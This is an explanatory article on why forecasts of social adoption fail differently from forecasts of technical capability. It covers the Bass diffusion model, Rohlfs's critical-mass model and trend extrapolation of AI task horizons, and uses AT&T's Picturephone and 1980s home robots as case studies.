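# Why forecasts of social adoption fail differently from forecasts of technical capability

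## What a technology forecast can get wrong

A technology forecast estimates how a technology will develop over a stated period. *Technology forecasting*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, lists three things to estimate: capability, cost and diffusion (the spread of a technology through a population). Governments and companies rely on these estimates to plan research budgets or write rules for machines that are not yet on sale.

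A capability forecast predicts that a technology will be able to do a stated task by a stated date, while an adoption forecast predicts how many people or organisations will use it, how soon and how much. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, makes a capability forecast. It projects the dates at which these agents will manage programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, a week, a month or a year. It adds that the dates are "not a forecast of product replacement", which would be an adoption forecast, because the trend behind them cannot show when companies will stop buying software from their vendors.

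### From prototype to everyday use

Several steps separate a machine that works in a laboratory from one that people rely on. Engineers have to build a prototype that does the task. A manufacturer has to turn the prototype into a product at a price buyers can pay. Regulators, courts and insurers have to permit it. In practice, bystanders have to accept it too, because their objections can make a legal device unusable. People or organisations then have to adopt it. Adoption is distinct from depth of use, which is how often, and for how much of a task, adopters use the technology. A household that never rides its exercise bike counts as one adopter, the same as a household that rides it every morning.

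Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found a long gap between the development of a consumer durable and its launch. The longer this gap, the longer sales took to peak after launch. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, cite an average of ten years between launch and take-off for "really new" durables. So a forecaster who dates the prototype correctly but expects customers soon afterwards can be wrong by a decade.

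The order is looser than a list of steps suggests. Companies often sell a product while it is still poor, and competitors who enter the market later improve it. Regulators sometimes act only once a device is already on the street. But the sequence helps to locate where a prediction broke down, and four kinds of error go with it:

- A capability error: the technology could do the task much earlier or later than forecast.
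- A cost error: the technology worked, but its price was not what the forecast assumed.
- A permission error: the forecaster misjudged what regulators, courts, insurers or bystanders would allow.
- An acceptance error: the technology worked, buyers could afford it and nobody stood in the way, but people wanted it much less or much more than forecast.

A forecast can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about any of the four. Dismissing a product that later sells hundreds of millions of units is the same kind of error as predicting a market that never develops.

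The Dvorak keyboard is a textbook acceptance error. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s and was designed to slow typists down so that early typewriters would not jam. In 1932 August Dvorak, at the University of Washington, designed a more comfortable and efficient layout. It never spread, even after personal computers eliminated jamming. A forecaster in 1932 could have correctly predicted a better keyboard but wrongly expected typists to switch to it. This counts as an acceptance error only if Dvorak's layout really was much better. If its advantage was slight, typists had little reason to relearn their trade, and the mistake was to overestimate what the keyboard could do.

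### Predicting what a machine will do

The simplest way to forecast a technical capability is trend extrapolation. The forecaster picks a measurable property, plots its past values against time, fits a line and extends it. If growth is exponential, the forecaster uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubles about every two years.

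In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) measured the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They tested 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend gave a release date between mid-2028 and mid-2030 for a model that could do month-long software tasks, or as early as 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

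That second date points to the method's main weakness, which is that the forecast depends on which years the forecaster fits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, on an updated version of the same tests, task length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. Going from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to tasks of one working month (167 hours) takes about 4.4 doublings, or roughly 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one. Growth rates change for reasons that the earlier data don't reflect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration on several measures to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A trend can also flatten as a technology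 nears a physical or economic limit.

Extrapolators can at least work from past measurements of the quantity they are forecasting. Where no such measurements exist, forecasters ask experts to estimate a date. The usual formal method is the Delphi survey, a repeated questionnaire in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it, and forecasters first applied it to technology in the 1960s. The experts answer anonymously so that reputation and forcefulness influence the group less than they would in a meeting. Anonymity doesn't correct errors that all the experts share, such as the common tendency, described by IEEE, to expect too much progress in the near term and too little in the long term.

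### Predicting how many people will use it

Before a product goes on sale, there are no past sales to extrapolate from. Managers rely most often on their own judgement, according to surveys of company practice that Goodwin and colleagues review, and they often have a stake in the forecast. When projects compete for money, a product's champions have reason to exaggerate its prospects, and people who have spent years developing something tend to notice the evidence in its favour. Delphi surveys can also be used, but one study found them in only 8 percent of new-product forecasts.

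An alternative is to ask customers whether they intend to buy. A typical survey describes the product and asks how likely the respondent is to buy it within a given number of months, with five possible answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a finding that 70 to 90 percent of market-research clients regularly use such questions. Stated intentions correlate with later purchases, but imperfectly. People who intend to buy and then don't are more common than people who buy without having intended to. Analysts correct for this by discounting the answers, using data on similar products to estimate what fraction of each group went on to buy.

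How well purchase intentions predict sales depends on how well respondents know the product. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested four ways of turning intentions into sales forecasts, using data on cars and wireless services. All four were more accurate than extrapolating past sales, and averaging them cut the error by about a third compared with extrapolation. But people already understood these products. With a really new product, respondents have to guess how they will react, and many will decide only after hearing from friends who bought first. They may also overstate their interest in products that make them look good. The best result Goodwin and colleagues found for a new product came from a study that asked students about buying phones with satellite navigation at several future dates. The study looked at most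 24 months ahead, and Goodwin and colleagues doubt that people can predict their own purchases two to five years out.

Forecasters also reason by analogy, assuming that a new product will follow the path of an older one. To forecast American subscriptions to satellite television from 1994 to 1999, managers had to judge whether the pattern would look more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. Choosing the right analogy is difficult. In one experiment, Goodwin and colleagues scored consumer electronics on 13 features, such as portability and price relative to wages, and used the most similar older products to forecast the new ones. They found only weak evidence that this beat picking older products at random. Forecasts did improve when they averaged about five analogies instead of relying on one.

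Even a well-matched analogy has two further problems. It may suggest the shape of the adoption path, with a slow start and a later rush, but it is unlikely to give a reliable figure for the eventual size of the market. Recorded analogies are also mostly successes, because failed products leave short sales records or none. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn point out in *The Bass Model* that a forecaster who borrows from past products will therefore get an encouraging answer for almost anything.

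### The diffusion curve

The standard account of how adoption unfolds comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* went through five editions between 1962 and 2003. Rogers sorted people by how early they take up something new: innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. He later wished the last label were less negative, according to *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals*. The groups matter because most people can't tell in advance whether something new will suit them, so they wait for evidence from others whose judgement they trust. As a result, adoption is slow until roughly 10 to 25 percent of the group has joined, then fast, then slow again as the holdouts adopt, according to Orr's (2003) review of the fourth edition, *Diffusion of Innovations, by Everett Rogers (1995)*. Cumulative adoption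 plotted over time forms an S-shaped curve, known as the diffusion curve.

Rogers also named five qualities that affect the speed of adoption: advantage over what people already use, fit with their habits and values, ease of use, the chance to try the technology first, and results that others can see. *Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans*, which applies the theory to cancer screening, cites an estimate that these qualities explain 49 to 87 percent of the variation in adoption rates. But adoption depends on how users perceive these qualities, and before launch there are hardly any users whose perceptions a forecaster could measure.

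Frank Bass turned the S-curve into an equation. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, started from the assumption that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Write F(t) for the fraction of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. In the Bass model, someone who has not yet adopted does so at the rate p + qF(t). The number p, the coefficient of innovation, is the pull that acts on people whatever others do, for instance through advertising or press reports. The number q, the coefficient of imitation, is the extra pull from existing adopters, and it counts for more as F(t) grows. Starting from zero adopters, this rule gives

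F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

and the number of adopters at time t is mF(t). Here m is the ceiling, the share of people or organisations that will ever adopt, written as a number of adopters. When q is larger than p, as it usually is, new adoptions climb to a peak at time ln(q/p)/(p+q) and then decline. When p is larger, the best period is the first, as with a blockbuster film. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it reproduced the height and timing of their sales peaks well.

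F(t) does not depend on the ceiling, m. It runs from 0 to 1 whether m is a few enthusiasts or the whole population. Real ceilings vary widely. *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted* (Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias, 2012) notes that refrigerators and televisions reached practically every home, while dishwashers reached only a fraction of households.

To see why that matters to a forecaster, suppose that product A will eventually have 100 million adopters, with p = 0.01, and that product B will have only 20 million, with p = 0.05. Both have an imitation coefficient, q, of 0.4, which is ordinary, since *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives averages between 0.38 and 0.53. B's p is fairly high, though Lilien and colleagues use 0.1 in their own illustration.

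| Years after launch | Adopters of A (millions) | Adopters of B (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 18.2 |
| 20 | 98.9 | 20.0 |

After one year the two products are indistinguishable, and after two they differ by about 7 percent, which a price cut or strong Christmas sales could easily produce. After ten years A has more than three times as many adopters as B. At launch there is nobody to imitate, so new adopters arrive at the rate p times m, which is 1 million a year for both A's large, lukewarm market and B's small, keen one. The paths separate clearly only as B begins to run out of potential adopters, and by then the manufacturer has built its factories. B's sales peak after 4.6 years and A's after 9.0.

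If adoption followed the formula exactly, a forecaster could work out the ceiling from the tiny early difference, but real adoption is noisy. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the forecaster already knows q and the initial inflow of independent buyers, so only the ceiling is unknown, as with products A and B. It proves that even then, no unbiased method, meaning one that does not lean high or low on average, can reliably estimate a ceiling of N adopters until the number of adopters so far is at least of the order of N^(2/3). For a product with a million eventual adopters, that is around 10,000 people. Because growth driven by imitation is exponential at first, reaching N^(2/3) takes about two-thirds of the time to the sales peak. The wait is shorter where more people buy independently of others, and can become negligible. It is longest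 for products that spread by word of mouth or through network effects, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the rest.

The other parameters are much easier to learn. Baek and colleagues showed this with records of flu seasons, which are modeled with closely related mathematics. Two-thirds of the way to a season's peak, about half of their estimates of the peak were off by more than 50 percent. When they supplied the correct size of the affected population, almost 90 percent of the estimates were within 50 percent of the actual peak.

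Early in adoption, a small error in the measured growth rate can cause a large error in the estimated ceiling. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) considers a model in which all adoption is imitation and rearranges it to give the ceiling as m = qY/(q − r), where q is the imitation coefficient, Y is the number of adopters so far and r is their current growth rate. At this stage r is almost equal to q, so the denominator is close to zero. If q is 0.4, a measured growth rate of 0.38 implies a ceiling 20 times the present number of adopters, while a rate of 0.36 implies a ceiling only 10 times that number. When analysts fit the ceiling by computer anyway, the estimate tends to be too low. Van Den Bulte and Lilien observed in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the estimated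 ceiling is often close to the number of people who had already adopted when the data ended.

The usual remedy is to set the ceiling without using the sales data. Lilien and colleagues recommend surveying long-term purchase intentions and using the sales data only to estimate p and q. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), which forecasts battery-electric cars in Germany, instead tries ceilings of 10, 20 and 30 million. Once the forecast includes all the sales data to date, the projections for 20 and 30 million look much alike, while the one for 10 million starts to fall below them after 2030. This is reassuring for an insurer planning the next few years, but it also means that sales so far are compatible with either of the two higher ceilings. The paper, too, suggests using consumer surveys to choose, but the most important number in the forecast would then depend on people's guesses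 about their own behaviour far in the future.

The basic model also counts only first purchases, so it doesn't measure how much people use the product. It assumes that existing adopters always encourage others to buy, although disappointed buyers can discourage them. It also holds the ceiling on adoption fixed, although a lower price or a change in the law can create new potential customers. An adoption forecast can therefore get the ceiling wrong for reasons unrelated to taste.

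### How to judge a forecast afterwards

To sort a failed prediction into one of the four kinds of error, we need a dated record. It must show who forecast what, for which year, and on what assumptions about price. It must also show when the technology could first do the task outside a demonstration, what it cost then, and whether it was legal and publicly accepted. Finally, it must show how many people adopted the technology and how much they used it.

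Suppose a forecaster predicted in 1990 that a tenth of households would own a certain machine by 2000. If no such machine worked until 2005, the forecaster made a capability error. If it worked in 1995 but cost ten times what the forecaster had assumed, that was a cost error. If it was cheap but illegal, that was a permission error. The record shows an acceptance error only if the machine was on open sale at the expected price and just one household in a hundred bought it. A single forecast can contain several of these errors, and an early one may hide a later one. For example, if the machine never worked, nobody found out whether households would have wanted it.

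Acceptance is the easiest of the four labels to misuse, because any product that failed to sell can look like one people didn't want. The label needs separate evidence, such as people who could have had the product but declined it, or who bought it and stopped using it. Forecasts that came true need the same scrutiny, because errors can cancel out. A forecaster who overestimated both how much people would want a product and its price may still predict the right number of users.

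## Videophones, from the Picturephone to video calls

A videophone is a telephone that also carries moving pictures of the people talking. The idea is nearly as old as the telephone. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* identifies an 1878 cartoon in the British magazine *Punch* as possibly its first appearance. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the American telephone network, known as the Bell System, and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, made the most determined attempt to sell one. AT&T put dates and numbers on its forecasts, so they can be checked against what happened.

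### From demonstration to service

In April 1930 Bell Labs let reporters sit in a booth in Manhattan and see and talk to someone in another booth across town. Baird (1971), in *The Picturephone System*, acknowledged that engineers had shown the idea to be feasible long before they had the technology to sell it, and that they developed most of that technology in the 1960s.

AT&T showed its Picturephone to the public at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Staff picked visitors at random, let them use it for about ten minutes and interviewed them, according to Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was*. Most of the nearly 700 people who answered a survey rated it highly, and 45 percent saw a need for one at home. That June the company also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost between $16 and $27. Only about 70 people tried them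 in the first six months, according to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*. Neither the fair nor the booths revealed much about demand for a set on one's own desk, because the fair offered a free novelty, while a booth call was very expensive and required the other person to travel to a booth too.

The Mod II, the Picturephone that AT&T eventually put on sale, had a black-and-white screen of about 5.5 by 5 inches and displayed 30 pictures a second. Each set needed two extra pairs of telephone wires, with equipment to correct the signal about every mile. On one type of long-distance coaxial cable, a video call used as much capacity as 300 voice calls. Commercial service began in Pittsburgh in July 1970 and cost $160 a month, plus charges for extra minutes, according to *The Picturephone Mod II*, part of an online exhibition at New York University.

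### What AT&T expected and what it got

Julius Molnar, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, made the boldest forecast in 1969, a year before the Picturephone's launch. In *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the laboratory's magazine, he predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century, as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He also expected it to make many trips unnecessary and reduce the need for dense cities. His colleague Irwin Dorros thought large corporations would adopt it first and households would follow gradually.

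AT&T forecast "perhaps one million sets in use" by 1980, in a business that might be worth a billion dollars a year, and hoped for 100,000 sets by 1975. NYU reports that Pittsburgh had 32 sets in 1972 and that Chicago, the largest market, peaked at 453 in early 1973. Gizmodo reports 100 subscribers nationwide in 1973, falling to nine by 1977. The two counts might differ because one company could rent several sets. Even the higher count was only about 0.5% of what AT&T hoped for by 1975. AT&T halted the project in mid-1973, after spending about $500 million on development.

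The forecast for 1980 implied a price roughly half of what AT&T charged at launch. A billion dollars from a million sets is $1,000 per set per year, or about $83 a month. Molnar hoped that integrated circuits, better cables and picture compression would make the service cheaper. Even if businesses had wanted it, the forecast depended on a large fall in cost that had not yet happened.

Outside forecasters were optimistic too. *A Study of Trends in the Demand for Information Transfer* (Hough, Fratessa and colleagues, 1970), a Stanford Research Institute report for NASA, projected American demand for communications from 1970 to 1990. Videotelephones had no sales history to extrapolate, so the institute used the early growth of cars, television, telephones and the telegraph. It projected that video traffic of all kinds would grow by 35 percent a year, against 8 percent for voice. Over twenty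 years, video traffic would multiply by about 400 and voice by less than five. Hough and colleagues presented these figures as the most that could reasonably be expected. But they had drawn only on technologies that succeeded, a bias that Lilien and colleagues warn about in forecasts by analogy.

### What the trials found

In a 1960s text reprinted in Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone*, Bell wrote that it needed to know what customers would want after the novelty had worn off. It ran trials at the chemical company Union Carbide from 1965, then among staff at AT&T's headquarters and Bell Labs, and from February 1969 with 41 sets in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse Electric. Bell Labs described the Westinghouse users as enthusiastic, but it reported this within about four months, when the novelty may well not have worn off.

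NYU's *The Echo of Innovation* quotes one trial user who thought the Picturephone worked well only if the two people had already met in person. Another had trouble discussing long statistical tables when the other person had no copy, and a third worried about the security of sensitive material.

Molnar had come across similar doubts. He wrote in 1969 that most newcomers either imagined using the set to show documents and objects or worried about how they would look on the other person's screen. He attributed both reactions to inexperience, because regular users at Bell Labs and AT&T had found that seeing a face was the main benefit. But those users worked for the companies developing the product.

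A. Michael Noll, an engineer who had worked at Bell Labs and later managed market research at AT&T, sided with the newcomers. NYU's *The PicturePhone* reproduces his recollection that AT&T's original research had shown that businesses wanted to send mostly graphics, a need the fax machine later met. Noll also thought that large companies could not run such studies objectively, because once top managers had committed to a product, their staff would report only the positive findings. This is one insider's account, written after the failure, but it fits the evidence that managers' stake in a product biases their forecasts.

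### Why a useful network can fail to start

A videophone is useless if nobody else has one, so its value depends entirely on network effects. In the spring after AT&T gave up on the Picturephone, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, worked out how these effects influence demand. *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (Rohlfs, 1974) used a new video service as an example.

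Rohlfs looked for groups of users that would be stable at a given price, meaning that nobody in the group wants to leave and nobody outside wants to join. The same population can have several such groups at the same price. If the service is worthless without other users, the empty group is always one of them, because nobody wants to be the only subscriber.

His simplest model assumes that people care how many others are connected, but not who they are. Suppose that the service is worth a × n a month to a given person. Here n is the share of the population already connected, and a is what the service would be worth to that person if everyone had it. Rohlfs's example spreads a evenly across the population from 0 to 100. At a price of 16, people subscribe if a × n is at least 16, so they need an a of at least 16/n. The share of the population above that threshold is 1 − 0.16/n. The network stops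 growing or shrinking when this share equals the share already connected:

n = 1 − 0.16/n, which rearranges to n(1 − n) = 0.16

The solutions are n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. If a quarter of the population is connected, 36 percent want to be. Once they have joined, 56 percent want to be connected, then 71, then 78, and the network settles at 80 percent. But if only 19 percent are connected at first, just under 16 percent want to stay. After the rest leave, the service isn't worth 16 to anyone, and it collapses. So 20 percent is the critical mass the network must exceed to grow by itself rather than shrink to nothing, while 80 percent and zero are both stable.

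| Monthly price | Critical mass | Stable size once past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% |
| 24 | 40% | 60% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 25 | none | no network survives |

No network survives at a price above 25, because n(1 − n) is never larger than a quarter. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, points out that this is odd, because three-quarters of the population would pay more than 25 for a network that included everyone. Suppose everyone is connected and the price is 26. The 26 percent who value the full network at less than the price leave, which makes it less valuable to the other 74 percent. Membership drops to 65 percent, then 60 percent, and eventually to zero.

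This makes sales figures hard to interpret. In the Bass model, buyers who act independently of others always get growth started, but in Rohlfs's model, when hardly anyone is connected, people who would love a complete network don't subscribe, and neither do people who are indifferent to it. So we can't tell from the few hundred Picturephones in Chicago alone whether Americans disliked video calls.

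Rohlfs suggested that a company could reach critical mass by giving the service free to a carefully chosen group for a limited time, or by starting with a very low price and raising it as membership grew. He warned that a giveaway too small to reach critical mass would be "worse than useless". AT&T did roughly the opposite, charging $160 a month from the start.

An objection to blaming critical mass alone comes from Rohlfs's own paper. Most people talk mainly to a few contacts, so two people who value talking to each other enough can form a self-sufficient network. Rohlfs thought the telephone had largely started this way, as private lines between pairs. By the same logic, a company in 1970 could have rented two Picturephones for its two busiest executives for $320 a month, but hardly any did. However, two executives in downtown Pittsburgh could walk to each other's offices. The pairs with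 the most to gain worked in different cities, and NYU lists poor connections between cities among the service's limitations.

### The VideoPhone 2500

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, a colour model that worked on ordinary telephone lines, though these limited the picture quality. Its 3.3-inch screen showed at most ten frames a second, or only two at the sharpest setting, compared with about 30 on broadcast television. Each phone cost $1,499, and the video worked only if the person at the other end had one too.

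For *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), five students at Washington University in St. Louis asked 15 people in computing and telecommunications what share of American businesses and households would own videophones by 2002. The median answers were 20 percent of businesses and 1 percent of households, but individual answers to both questions ranged from zero to 70 percent. One respondent, who worked at AT&T, answered zero to both and called the videophone a dead end. Another thought a combined videophone, computer and television might be in every home by around 2012, once networks were fast enough.

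The students also surveyed 139 members of the public in three American towns and cities. They first asked how likely people would be to use a videophone if cost were not a factor. About 43 percent said they were likely or highly likely to use one, and 44 percent said they were unlikely or highly unlikely to. Then they asked for the highest price people would pay. Of the 136 who answered, 105 wouldn't pay as much as $500, and only four would pay $1,500 or more.

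This was a small survey of passers-by, most of whom had presumably never used a videophone, but its two questions help separate cost from acceptance. The price ruled out nearly everyone, but even a free phone would have won over fewer than half. The phone sold poorly, and NYU's *The Videophone 2500* reports that price cuts and rental offers failed to save it.

### Competing explanations

In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll argued that the Picturephone's failure had little to do with technology or cost. In his view, seeing the other person added little to a telephone call, and some users found video calls worse than ordinary ones. As evidence, he cited informal polls at his lectures, in which some people said they would like to see the person at the other end of the line but few or none wanted to be seen. Several people said they would pay extra to avoid having video.

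A show of hands in a lecture hall is weak evidence, because few people will say in front of an audience that they want to be seen. But AT&T's own tests suggest the same conclusion. Ackerman and colleagues cite a report that users let a videophone ring 11 times on average before answering, while they fixed their hair and clothes and straightened their desks. The asymmetry in Noll's polls also calls into question Rohlfs's assumption that subscribing never makes anyone worse off. If Noll was right, some people would refuse video even if it were free.

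*Prospects for video telephony*, a 1995 reply in the same journal, said that Noll had overstated his case. It pointed to recent trials in which people kept using videophones, and predicted that people would use them at home mostly for routine social calls. The 1992 public survey also counts against the strongest version of Noll's claim, because it found the public evenly divided when cost was set aside.

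Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, attributed the failure to five causes: the cost, a depressed economy, the lack of a critical mass, the absence of any real consumer need, and people's dislike of being observed. This explanation is probably closer to the truth than any single cause, but harder to test. The causes also affect one another. A high price raises the critical mass, and people who see little need for a product find almost any price too high.

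In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito treated failure as a social judgement on a system that had been plausible in its time. The Bell documents give this view some support. Engineers designed the Picturephone network to carry computer data as well as faces, and the Westinghouse sets could dial into a computer and display its answers. Judging the project only by how many people wanted to see each other misses how much of the later information network its designers had in mind. NYU's *Illusion of Failure* quotes Lipartito's point that when a bold project fails, others continue in the same direction.

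That is a reasonable way to judge a project, but AT&T's forecast of the number of sets in a given year was still wrong by a factor of about two thousand. *When Media Are New*, a study of how people take up electronic media, discusses Lipartito's critique but mostly uses the ordinary test of whether a product met the goals its makers had at launch.

### How video calls spread

For most of the 1990s, predictions of imminent success kept failing. *Distance Multimedia* (2008) recalls its author's 1996 forecast that videoconferencing would become mainstream by the end of the decade, and admits that 1996 was instead the start of a sharp decline for companies in the business. Lindbergh, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Video Telephony*, still described video as a niche application and noted that most conference rooms lacked it despite falling prices.

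Video calling finally spread as a feature of devices people had bought for other reasons. Webcams brought it to home computers. Skype, launched in 2003 for free voice calls over the internet, added video a few years later. Apple introduced FaceTime on the iPhone in 2010. By then a video call cost nothing beyond the internet connection people already paid for.

AT&T greatly overestimated demand for the videophone but greatly underestimated demand for the mobile phone, which eventually gave most people a way to make video calls. According to *When Media Are New*, the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told the company in the 1980s that the total market for mobile phones would be 900,000 subscribers by 2000. AT&T left the business and later paid $16 billion to get back in.

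Rohlfs's model helps explain why free software succeeded where a rented set had failed. As the price approaches zero, the critical mass does too, so a service can start with a handful of users. Joining also no longer required much commitment. Schmalensee said in 2011 that he had two video services on his computer and no reason to care which would become more popular, because he could use either whenever it was useful.

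Many people had video calling by 2013, but they didn't use it much. Gizmodo observed that year that people used Skype to see relatives on holidays or FaceTime to meet a new employer, and that most seemed to save video for special occasions. Other ways of communicating worked just as well for everyday conversation.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed this in a few weeks by closing offices, schools and other meeting places. Zoom, which sells software for video meetings, reported about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020. These figures count a person who joins five meetings in a day five times, so they are a better measure of use than of the number of users. A thirtyfold rise in four months is far too fast to be explained by a change in taste or a drop in price. It happened because people who already had the technology suddenly could no longer meet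 in person.

### Were the forecasts only premature?

On one reading of this history, Molnar was right about the videophone and wrong only about the date. People did come to want video calls, which do replace some trips, as he said they would. On this view, the main problem was cost. A video call in 1970 used as much network capacity as 300 voice calls, and demand appeared once compression and the internet had made that capacity almost free.

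The years between the first free video calls and the pandemic count against this reading. If price had been the only obstacle, video should have displaced the ordinary telephone call, as Molnar predicted, soon after video calls became free. Instead, people with free video on their phones kept making voice calls and sending texts, and saved video for occasions when seeing someone mattered. Molnar made an acceptance error about how much people would use video, and the error would have remained even if AT&T had been able to give the Picturephone away.

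The product people adopted was also different in some respects. It was free and came with a device they already owned. Many of the calls were arranged in advance, which deals with the problem of the 11 rings, because someone who expects a call can tidy the desk beforehand. Video was also optional, but it had been optional on earlier videophones too. Picturephone customers chose between voice and video by pressing a button before dialling, and the VideoPhone 2500 had a shutter over the lens. If being able to stay unseen had been enough to win people over, both products should have done better.

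The pandemic figures also suggest that video competes with meetings more than with telephone calls. A video call is a poor substitute for being in the same room but much better than not meeting. AT&T's forecasters expected the Picturephone to replace some meetings, but they described it mainly as the next step after the telephone. Their forecast of a million sets depended on businesses paying a large premium to improve calls that already worked.

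AT&T's forecast for 1980 contains at least two of the four kinds of error. The Picturephone did what its designers had promised, so there was no capability error in the narrow sense, although decades passed before anyone could provide the same service at a price households would pay. There was a clear cost error, since the forecast implied a price of $83 a month and AT&T charged $160. There is little sign of a permission error. No regulator or court obstructed video calls, and Ackerman and colleagues thought in 1992 that existing privacy law would probably be adequate. There was also an acceptance error, but it is hard to measure because few people ever had the chance to try a Picturephone with most of their contacts connected.

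Noll also made an acceptance error. He was right that the VideoPhone 2500 would fail and about why many people disliked being on camera, but he also concluded that "there is no need for face-to-face telecommunication". That was a forecast about every future videophone, based on people's reactions to expensive models when hardly anyone they knew had one.

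## Home robots

Forecasters have expected a robot that does the housework since at least the 1960s. The Picturephone worked when it went on sale, but no company could build a household robot by the dates forecasters gave, so for decades nobody could find out how many households would want one.

### Predictions from 1964 to 1975

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes one of the first large Delphi surveys, run at RAND. Its 82 participants were divided into six panels, each of which returned about 15 questionnaires per round. The automation panel considered the widespread use of robots for collecting refuse, inspecting sewers and serving as "household slaves" as a single item. That makes the forecast hard to score, because robots now inspect sewers but don't run households. In their summary, Gordon and Helmer expected many menial robot services by 2000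 but listed household robots only among the things respondents found conceivable by 2100. The panel also thought a law protecting household jobs from automation was undesirable and unlikely to pass. Japan's government began running similar surveys of experts in 1971.

TIME's 1966 essay *The Futurists* predicted that by 2000 household robots would wash dishes, vacuum rugs, clean windows and cut the grass. It also cited sceptics who were sure that shopping from home by videophone would be feasible but unpopular, because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. The futurists had considered whether people would want remote shopping and underestimated how many would, but they took it for granted that the robots would work.

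The novelist Isaac Asimov was more accurate in 1964, when he predicted that robots would "neither be common nor very good in 2014" (reprinted in The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet*, 2014). He imagined that IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid that year, "large, clumsy, slow-moving" but able to tidy and clean. That was close to the state of the art. In 2010 a research robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels it had never seen before, taking about 25 minutes per towel.

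The most detailed early forecast came from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, in a talk printed in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*. He said in March 1975 that a useful and economical household robot "could be made almost immediately". It would start with floors. The owner would attach a handle and guide it around a room, and it would repeat the job when nobody was there. Setting the table and washing dishes would be harder. Fredkin thought that a manufacturer planning to build 250,000 robots could make them for $25,000 each, and that about a million large American houses would buy one because a servant cost more.

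Fredkin correctly predicted that floor cleaning would come first. But the first floor-cleaning robot to sell in large numbers arrived 27 years later, and it cost $200 when his figure of $25,000 would have been worth more than $80,000. He was far too optimistic about capability and greatly overestimated the cost, at least for a robot that only cleaned floors.

### The personal-robot companies

In the early 1980s several American companies began selling home robots. Heathkit, which made electronics kits, introduced the HERO 1 in 1982 at $1,500 as a kit or $2,500 assembled. Nolan Bushnell, the founder of the video-game company Atari, backed Androbot, whose first robot, TOPO, had no onboard computer and received commands by radio from an Apple II.

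Makers and consultants attached dates to their forecasts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house* quotes a consultant, J. M. Cabet, who in April 1984 counted about 4,000 personal robots in American homes and expected 4 to 5 million by 1990, or about 5 percent of households. To reach that total, the number of robots would have had to double about every seven months for six years. Cabet also expected the basic price to fall from about $1,700 to $1,000 within three years.

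A month later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Personal robots* reported that the industry expected a robot that vacuumed, washed windows and fetched things by the end of the decade, and a mobile companion like C-3PO from *Star Wars* some time after 2000. Joseph Bosworth, whose company made the RB5X robot, predicted that shoppers could buy a domestic robot at Sears, the department store, in six years. But the machines then on sale could lift at most half a pound, and getting that far had taken ten times the money and effort the pioneers had expected a few years earlier.

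Ohno (2018), in *Robotic, But Lovable*, gives sales of 14,000 for the HERO 1, 800 for the RB5X, 120 for the first TOPO and about 60 for the Gemini, the most advanced of the four. Together they sold about 15,000. The HERO 1 took eight years to sell that many, according to the reference site History of Information. Many of the robots went to schools and training courses. Even if all other models together sold several times as many, Cabet's forecast was at least 50 times too high.

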